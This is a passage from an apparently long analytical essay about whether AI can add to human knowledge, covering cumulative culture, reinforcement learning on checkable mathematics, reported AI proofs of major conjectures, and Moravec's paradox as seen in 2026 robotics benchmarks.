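People didn't create farming or science from nothing either. Human knowledge is largely cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones found out, adds a little and passes it on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected examples of skills that no individual could work out alone. Patel raised one of them, Arctic seal hunting, with Sutton. It takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and people have to copy their elders before they can improve anything.

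Another of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people lived on safely, but didn't prepare it the local way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. They had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their knowledge.

Culture also changes much faster than genes. When other animals die, nearly everything they have learned is lost, and the species keeps only what natural selection has recorded in its genes. A rough calculation that AI researchers have used to compare the two speeds supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that makes

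2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture takes about 126,000 steps in the time that genes take one.

Both inputs are guesses, and an adjustment in one brain is not equivalent to a round of natural selection, which compares thousands of individuals. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs are far off. If people passed on only one part in ten million, there would still be 126 cultural steps for each genetic one. History supports the conclusion more directly. About 500 generations of 20 years separate the first farmers, some 10,000 years ago, from people with computers, and human brains have changed very little in that time.

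If human inventions came mostly from accumulated knowledge, they depended less on extraordinary inventors than on many people who could learn a great deal and occasionally add to it. Human abilities grew suddenly when people began to pass on what they had learned, so that it was no longer lost when they died. Developers don't have to wait for a similar change in machines, because they train each model from the start on thousands of years of recorded knowledge.

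Sutton accepted Henrich's account when Patel described it, but called cultural learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He may be right about how much people learn in each way, but his view is less convincing as an explanation of why people have computers and other animals do not.

Inheriting a record doesn't guarantee that a learner can add to it, however. A culture whose members only copied would never grow.

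### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Text mostly records finished work. A published proof leaves out the approaches the mathematician tried and dropped, so a model trained only to continue such text sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and starting again. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this without showing it solutions, wherever a program can check the answer. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

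Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then produced a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so it can reward a proof that no person has seen.

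In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported similar training for a general language model. It gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers, without first showing it examples of worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. During training, the model also began to write much longer answers and recheck its own steps.

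Practice can take a model beyond what it could do at first. Suppose a proof has several steps, all of which must be right, and practice on short proofs raises the model's chance of getting each step right from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Steps in the proof | Success at 50% per step | Success at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 12% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.5% |

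At first the model solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. It would almost never solve a 40-step problem. After practising on ten-step problems, it solves 40-step ones often enough to learn from them too, even though it had not seen how to solve them in any text.

The calculation also shows that this method fails if the model would never try one of the necessary steps, because the checker then has nothing to reward. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but with up to hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues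 at Nvidia, also in 2025, trained a model for much longer, and it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed even with many attempts.

These results are compatible, because a model has to become reliable at short chains of steps before it can discover long ones. The original objection still has some force, since the steps themselves came from human text.

### Learning without human examples

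Some programs have learned to play games without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, played against itself for three days, and then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Silver and Sutton write that a later program, AlphaZero, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

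Karpathy objects that Go is a simple closed world, so it is hard to see how to do the same thing in the messy real world. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that programmers know exactly what each move does in Go and in formal mathematics, whereas a program that acts in the world has to learn for itself what its actions lead to.

In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to a language model in a method they called Absolute Zero. The model made up small programming puzzles, tried to solve them, and learned from its successes, while a computer checked the answers by running the programs. This training used no puzzles written by people, but the model had already learned English and Python from human text.

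The first speakers were given no rules and had no existing language to practise in. The experiments closest to their situation use small untrained agents, which have developed simple shared codes but not an open-ended language.

### Models that know only old text

Silver and Sutton argue that a model without access to the world would only echo the beliefs of its time. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. With text from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with text from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. They argue that people got beyond each of these ways of thinking only by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas.

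This seems right for some discoveries and wrong for others. Isaac Newton could check the law of gravity using numbers that astronomers had already published. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth 60² = 3,600 times more slowly than a falling apple:

9.8 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

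The acceleration needed to keep the Moon in its orbit is 4π²*r*/*T*², where *r* is its distance and *T* is the length of its orbit. This is also about 0.0027 m/s². A sufficiently clever reader of the old books could have found this without doing an experiment. But quantum mechanics grew partly out of measurements, made around 1900, of the light from hot objects, and no reader could have worked out those measurements from the books of 1800.

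Researchers can test whether a model can go beyond its training text by training it only on text from before some date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed stopping at 1911 and seeing whether the model could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Text from before 1911 already contained an important clue, which was that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory accounts for the difference.

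In late 2025 a group that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a set of small models trained on text that ends at dates between 1913 and 1946. They built the models to study how people of the time thought, not to test whether a model could make later discoveries. The models were trained on about 80 billion tokens, and Qwen 3 was trained on roughly 450 times as many. If a model like this failed to discover relativity, it might simply be too small.

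Success would also be hard to interpret. Later editions of old books can include modern introductions, and some scans are misdated, so hints of the answer could get into the training text. The researchers also know the answer and could give it away through their questions. Testing a model on an unsolved problem avoids these difficulties because nobody has a proof to leak.

### What was new in a proof by AI

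On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from its AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, a player assigns each variable a label from a fixed set, trying to satisfy rules about pairs of variables. Each rule matches the labels one to one, so one variable's label determines the other's.

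Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are each labeled 0, 1 or 2, and counting past 2 starts again at 0. The rules are that *y* is one more than *x*, *z* is one more than *y*, and *x* is one more than *z*. Labeling *x* as 0, *y* as 1 and *z* as 2 satisfies all three. If the last rule is instead that *x* equals *z*, at most two of the three rules can hold at once.

When all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because the player can try each label for one variable and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard if even a few rules have to fail. With enough labels, it would be NP-hard to tell a game in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

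Proofs of this kind often write each label in a highly redundant code, so that a test of a few places, with some random noise added, can detect whether the writer kept to a single label. The "long code" answers every possible yes-or-no question about the label, which takes 1,024 answers if there are ten possible labels. The "short code" answers only some of these questions.

The AI proof used neither. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read it on the evening of its release. Her husband quotes her impressions in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction". She also found the paper so badly written that people couldn't read it without help from AI. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work got around known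 impossibility results. She thought there might be a proof with a more natural code, but that mathematicians had a lot to learn from this one.

This is good evidence of invention, since Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and recognised that this one was different. But the question and the general approach of testing a code with noise came from people. A team of three computer scientists, led by Dor Minzer of MIT, had also proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how they hurried to publish it when they heard rumours of the AI proof, and 虎嗅's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they too had needed a new code. The AI proof extended a line of work that people were already pursuing.

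It is easier to see who contributed what in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge described finding the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It grew out of an argument Sergei Stepanov used to settle a similar question about a different kind of number system. Stepanov counted how many times over a function equals zero at a point, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count.

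Alpöge had worked on combining two ideas in a simplified setting and led the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed using a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would do the work of one repeated zero. For a calculation involving the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* lifts, or a thousand for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected the proposal to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude had moved far ahead near the end. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

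### Adding to a culture and starting one

In mathematics, these results show that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat it. The proofs may only recombine old ideas, but most human proofs do too, and mathematicians would give a person full credit for the new code or the chain of theta lifts.

Silver and Sutton expected machines to get past human knowledge by learning from experience, and used mathematics as their example. The results don't refute that view. The leading developers now routinely add reinforcement learning after pretraining, as Karpathy notes, so the proofs don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

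How far this success extends depends partly on how easily people can check the results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test. Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because the physical world has to be learned by observing it. The difference may be mainly in how long each test takes. A computer can check a proof or run a program many times a day, while a drug trial takes years and answers one question. That would make progress slower in medicine than in mathematics, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop at the limit of what people already know.

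Discoveries by AI have started to accumulate as human ones do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the proof used ideas from a distant field, and within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved the result. Developers can include both versions in the training text for later models.

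Khot and Riemann had stated their problems precisely, and mathematicians had spent centuries deciding what counts as a proof. The first speakers, by contrast, had no stated problem, no agreed signals to work with and no standard for judging whether they had succeeded. No AI result so far shows that machines could invent a language under those conditions, and proving more theorems would not show it. But no single person has done it either, so it isn't a fair test of whether a machine can make discoveries as a scientist does.

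If the hard step gave our ancestors the ability to add new ideas to what they had learned, models now have much of that ability, and they got it without repeating the step. If the step instead allowed a group with no culture to start one, machines may still lack what it provided. This would matter most where progress depends on forming a concept that nobody has yet and no checker can reward, as when people first thought of heat as motion or disease as infection. A model that knew only the medicine of 1800 and proposed that invisible living things cause disease, along with a way to test the idea, would be better evidence on this point than another mathematical proof.

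## Why machines mastered language before movement

In autumn 2026, the strongest AI models could prove famous conjectures but could not reliably load a dishwasher. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same pattern in 1988, when computers played checkers well but no robot could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation, based on how long ago each ability evolved, implies a very different view of language from the hard-steps model.

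### Old abilities and new ones

Moravec set out the explanation in *Mind Children*, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quotes the main passages. Natural selection has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. The results fill large parts of the human brain, so people see and walk without effort and assume both are simple. Abstract thought, by Moravec's estimate, may be less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so people are bad at it and machines can easily do better.

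Arithmetic is the extreme case. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and by 1873 had 707 digits, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer found more than a billion digits within a few months. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person has to concentrate hard to still the water, while a machine can use a shallow pan instead.

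On this view, language should be easy to engineer because it evolved so recently. Someone who follows Carter could instead take the late date as a sign that Earth was lucky to reach language at all, although a late date is poor evidence of that.

Both views could be right, because the hard-steps model is about how long evolution takes to find something, while Moravec's argument is about how much engineers have to reproduce once evolution has found it. Hanson's five-dial lock, for example, takes 100 hours on average to open by guessing, but anyone who knows its five digits can open it in seconds. Language could be like a short combination that was very hard to guess. Walking may be the reverse, a long series of small improvements that evolution found easily but that together give engineers a great deal to copy.

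Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, expects an ability to be hard to engineer if it is old and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age alone is not quite the right measure, because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. An animal gains little from communicating well while the others do it badly, so selection for communication was weak until human culture took off.

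Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. We judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best people outperform the average person. Selection has made nearly everyone good at controlling their muscles, so muscle control looks easy. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, so mathematical research looks hard.

### Three predictors and six abilities

At least two factors other than evolutionary age could predict what AI will learn first. If engineers struggle with whatever evolution rarely produced, AI should be late to learn abilities that evolved only once. If machines depend mainly on examples, AI should learn each ability when there is enough usable data for it.

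| Ability | Evolutionary age | Evolved only once? | Usable data | Approximate AI success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Abstract thought, perhaps under 100,000 years | Yes | Unlimited, since the rules settle every result | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion |
| Face recognition | At least 25 million years | No; monkeys, sheep and some wasps do it | Millions of labelled photographs | About 2014, on a standard test |
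| Walking | Over 340 million years | No | Unlimited, from simulators | About 2020, for robot dogs on rough ground |
| Fluent language | Probably 135,000 to 500,000 years | As far as anyone knows | Trillions of words | 2020 to 2022, with GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
| Mathematics | Abstract thought, as for chess | Yes | Books, papers and problems with checkable answers | 2024 in competitions, 2026 in research |
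| Household manipulation | Tens of millions of years, for grasping hands | No | Very little | Not yet reliable |

Of the six abilities, chess, language and mathematics are recent and exist only in humans, while the other three are old and evolved several times. Age and uniqueness therefore always give opposite predictions about which group AI should master first. Comparing each ability in one group with each in the other gives nine pairs, one of which is a tie because AI mastered walking and fluent language at about the same time. Age predicts the order correctly in five of the other eight pairs and uniqueness in three, so neither does much better or worse than chance.

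The amount of available data is a better explanation, although it makes fewer predictions. Household manipulation is the only ability on the list with very little data, and the only one machines still lack. But data does not explain why mathematics took so long, since there were plenty of mathematical books and papers well before 2024. It is also easier to recognise which data is usable after machines have learned an ability. Nobody had a large collection of recorded walking, and researchers found out by trying that simulated walking was good enough.

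Computing power also affected the timing. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in computer vision to 2012 or 2013, though researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind it by the 1980s. They also needed graphics chips, which came into use for AI only later.

The main reason to think language was an improbable evolutionary step is that only humans have it. Many animals handle objects well, yet engineers built machines that use language fluently before they built machines that could do the same. This is evidence against the assumption that whatever was improbable for evolution is hard to engineer, but it is limited evidence because the machines learned from people who could already talk.

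### What writing records and movement does not

A language model has to produce words, and a text records every word its writer chose. People write in the course of ordinary life, so developers had trillions of examples to use. The examples also came as symbols, which a computer can store and compare exactly.

Nobody leaves a similar record of picking up a glass. To learn this by prediction, a robot would need to know what the hand felt at each moment and how hard the muscles then pulled. A video shows only where the hand went. Suppose someone lifts a glass of mass *m* between finger and thumb. To stop it slipping, each must press with a force of at least

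*F* = *mg* / 2μ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ measures how much friction there is between skin and glass. For a 300-gram glass, the force is about 2.9 newtons if the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, and about 7.4 newtons if it is wet and μ is 0.2. The two lifts can look identical on film. A robot that copied the dry grip would drop the wet glass, and one that always squeezed hard would eventually crush a paper cup.

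The film doesn't record intentions either. Someone who turns a cup slightly may be reaching for the handle or avoiding a wet patch, and a robot needs to know which before it can do the same with a different cup. Robots' hands also differ from ours. The robotics company Physical Intelligence took on a set of household challenges but did not attempt to hang up an inside-out dress shirt, because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

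*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the two kinds of data by how long a person would need to get through them. The table also includes a figure from IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, which reports that the company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year.

| Collection | Years of continuous reading, viewing or robot operation |
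|---|---|
| Text and images used to train a large model | about 100,000 |
| All the videos on YouTube | about 35,000 |
| Package-sorting robots of Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, over four years | 22 |
| Scale AI's collection | over 11 |
| Largest set of recordings of people steering robots by remote control, by August 2025 | about 1 |

The first figure is plausible. The text used to train Qwen 3 would take between 90,000 and 270,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

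Goldberg says that at the current rate of collection, robots would need 100,000 years to gather as much data as chatbots have. But the rate is rising, as Scale AI's collection shows, and robots may not need as much. Goldberg advises putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering alongside AI, and learning from the data they record. Ambi already does this, so Goldberg has a commercial interest in the advice, though the data Ambi's robots have collected supports it.

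Data can also make up for a less efficient way of learning. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> by the age of 30. The large language model training run estimated earlier took about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 20 to 2,000 times as many. The model also gets far more text than any person reads. So the brain probably learns more efficiently, but in language engineers could make up the difference with more text and computing. The brain's advantage is probably larger in movement, because selection has worked on movement for longer, as Moravec argued, and engineers have had much less data to make up for it.

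### What simulation and video have added

Simulators solved much of the data problem for walking, because a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and a program can calculate those forces well enough. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian company Figure, describes how the company trained a controller to keep its humanoid robot balanced. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated robots in parallel and varied conditions at random so that the controller could not depend on any one of them. The controller then worked on real robots. Even at real-time speed, the simulation would produce about 23 years of experience every hour, as much as Ambi's robots collected in four years.

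Manipulation is much harder to simulate. As Goldberg explains, the effect of a gripper touching an object depends on slight bending and on friction that changes with microscopic details of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots that learn to handle objects in simulation often do well there but fail with real ones.

Video is becoming a better source of training data for robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the company Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. In September 2026 it tested the first results in 30 homes that its robots had never seen, on jobs such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained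 without the human data, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that film of people is very useful even though it does not record forces.

### Robots in late 2026

Engineers have also tried to give robots what language models learned from text. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this effort to SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and other software moved the robot. In 2023 Google trained RT-2, a language model that could also process images, on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced gripper positions directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics.

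OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Surprisingly, this general model briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark for specialised robot models, without having been built for robots. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on real robots, because simulation is cheap and repeatable but misses some of the physical difficulties, while real tests are slow and hard to reproduce.

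Several groups have since measured how well language models control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an independent test on a simulated humanoid. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports trials of Astra with a real arm. The robotics company Galbot tested Astra in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), sometimes together with a specialised robot model. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a test by the company XDOF in which Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled two real arms.

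| Task | Controller | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal, simulated humanoid | Every language model tested | 100% |
| Putting a block into a bowl, real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| 16 tasks with two real arms, 30 trials each | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41% |
| Household tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark | GPT-6 Astra with a robot model | 39% |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot, real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
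| Putting a dish into a dishwasher rack, simulated humanoid | All the language models together | 5 of 90 |

The same arm and model that put the block into the bowl 19 times out of 20 nearly always failed with the puzzle piece, which has to touch the edges of its slot in the right way. The robots did badly where small errors of contact matter, as Goldberg's explanation predicts. In Artificial Analysis's test, no model got any laundry into the washing machine, although GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano and worked the abacus perfectly.

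Another test shows the difference between knowing about an object and knowing how to handle it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated benchmark on which language models beat a specialised robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at general manipulation. People rarely write down how to hold a pot, and one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

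Speed is another obstacle. Galbot found that a simulated robot needed 250 calls to Astra to walk for 30 seconds, and each call took about 40 seconds. The program paused the simulated physics while the model computed, so the walk took about two and three-quarter hours. A real robot would have fallen over while waiting. Robots therefore still rely on small, fast controllers for balance, even when a language model decides where they go.

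Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks on RoboDojo, and that each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. But progress is fast. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent with two arms, double GPT-6 Astra's score two months earlier, and it unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in 143 earlier trials. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model designed for robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks and concludes that it is largely competent but not yet practical.

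These results complicate the data explanation. If robots could learn only from recordings of robots, models trained mainly on text and images should not have beaten the specialists. Some of what people have written about objects, space and cause evidently carries over to movement. Developers may also have trained the newest models on robot tasks. Playground suspects this because GPT-6.2 Astra is far better with robots than one would expect from its coding ability, but this can't be confirmed from public results.

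### Whether the paradox is a real pattern

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's claim on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as telling how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. Researchers seldom discuss either group, because the first is dull and the second offers little hope of progress. They focus on tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse.

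This selection alone could produce the paradox. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, of which 400 are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. On 80 per cent of the tasks, the difficulty is the same for both, but anyone who looks only at the last two groups will find that every task that is easy for one is hard for the other. The six abilities in the earlier table have the same fault, since they were included because people argue about them.

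Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was impressed by reasoning programs of the 1970s, but these worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules and failed on real problems, which require common sense. Reasoning may have evolved recently and still depend on what older parts of the brain learned about the world. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for engineers to copy. Language models are some evidence for this, because they became good at open-ended reasoning only after training on text on nearly every subject.

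A pattern drawn from a biased sample can still help forecasters if they apply it to the kind of task in that sample. Moravec's paradox has a mixed record. In December 2024, Erdil used it to predict that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Less than two years later, Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, while robots still struggled with dishes.

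Moravec's paradox was a poor guide to progress in vision. Researchers used to cite vision as an example of the paradox, but they stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Moravec's own forecasts were too optimistic about robots. Moravec (1998) found that the near-term projections in *Mind Children* had held up with one big exception, the household robots that had not appeared.

Narayanan warned in January 2026 that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough could come at any time. GPT-6 Astra's results eight months later support this warning. In the same essay, Narayanan was more sceptical about reasoning, and said that AI able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still far off. The mathematical proofs since then count against that, though Narayanan had suggested that the limit might be a lack of ways to check answers,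 and mathematics has very good ones.

Playground's projections vary widely with the assumed pace of progress. At the pace since September, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks within a year. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about one in four. On the faster projection, robots would be doing most of these tasks about five years after ChatGPT appeared, a short delay given that evolution worked on these abilities for tens of millions of years longer than on language.
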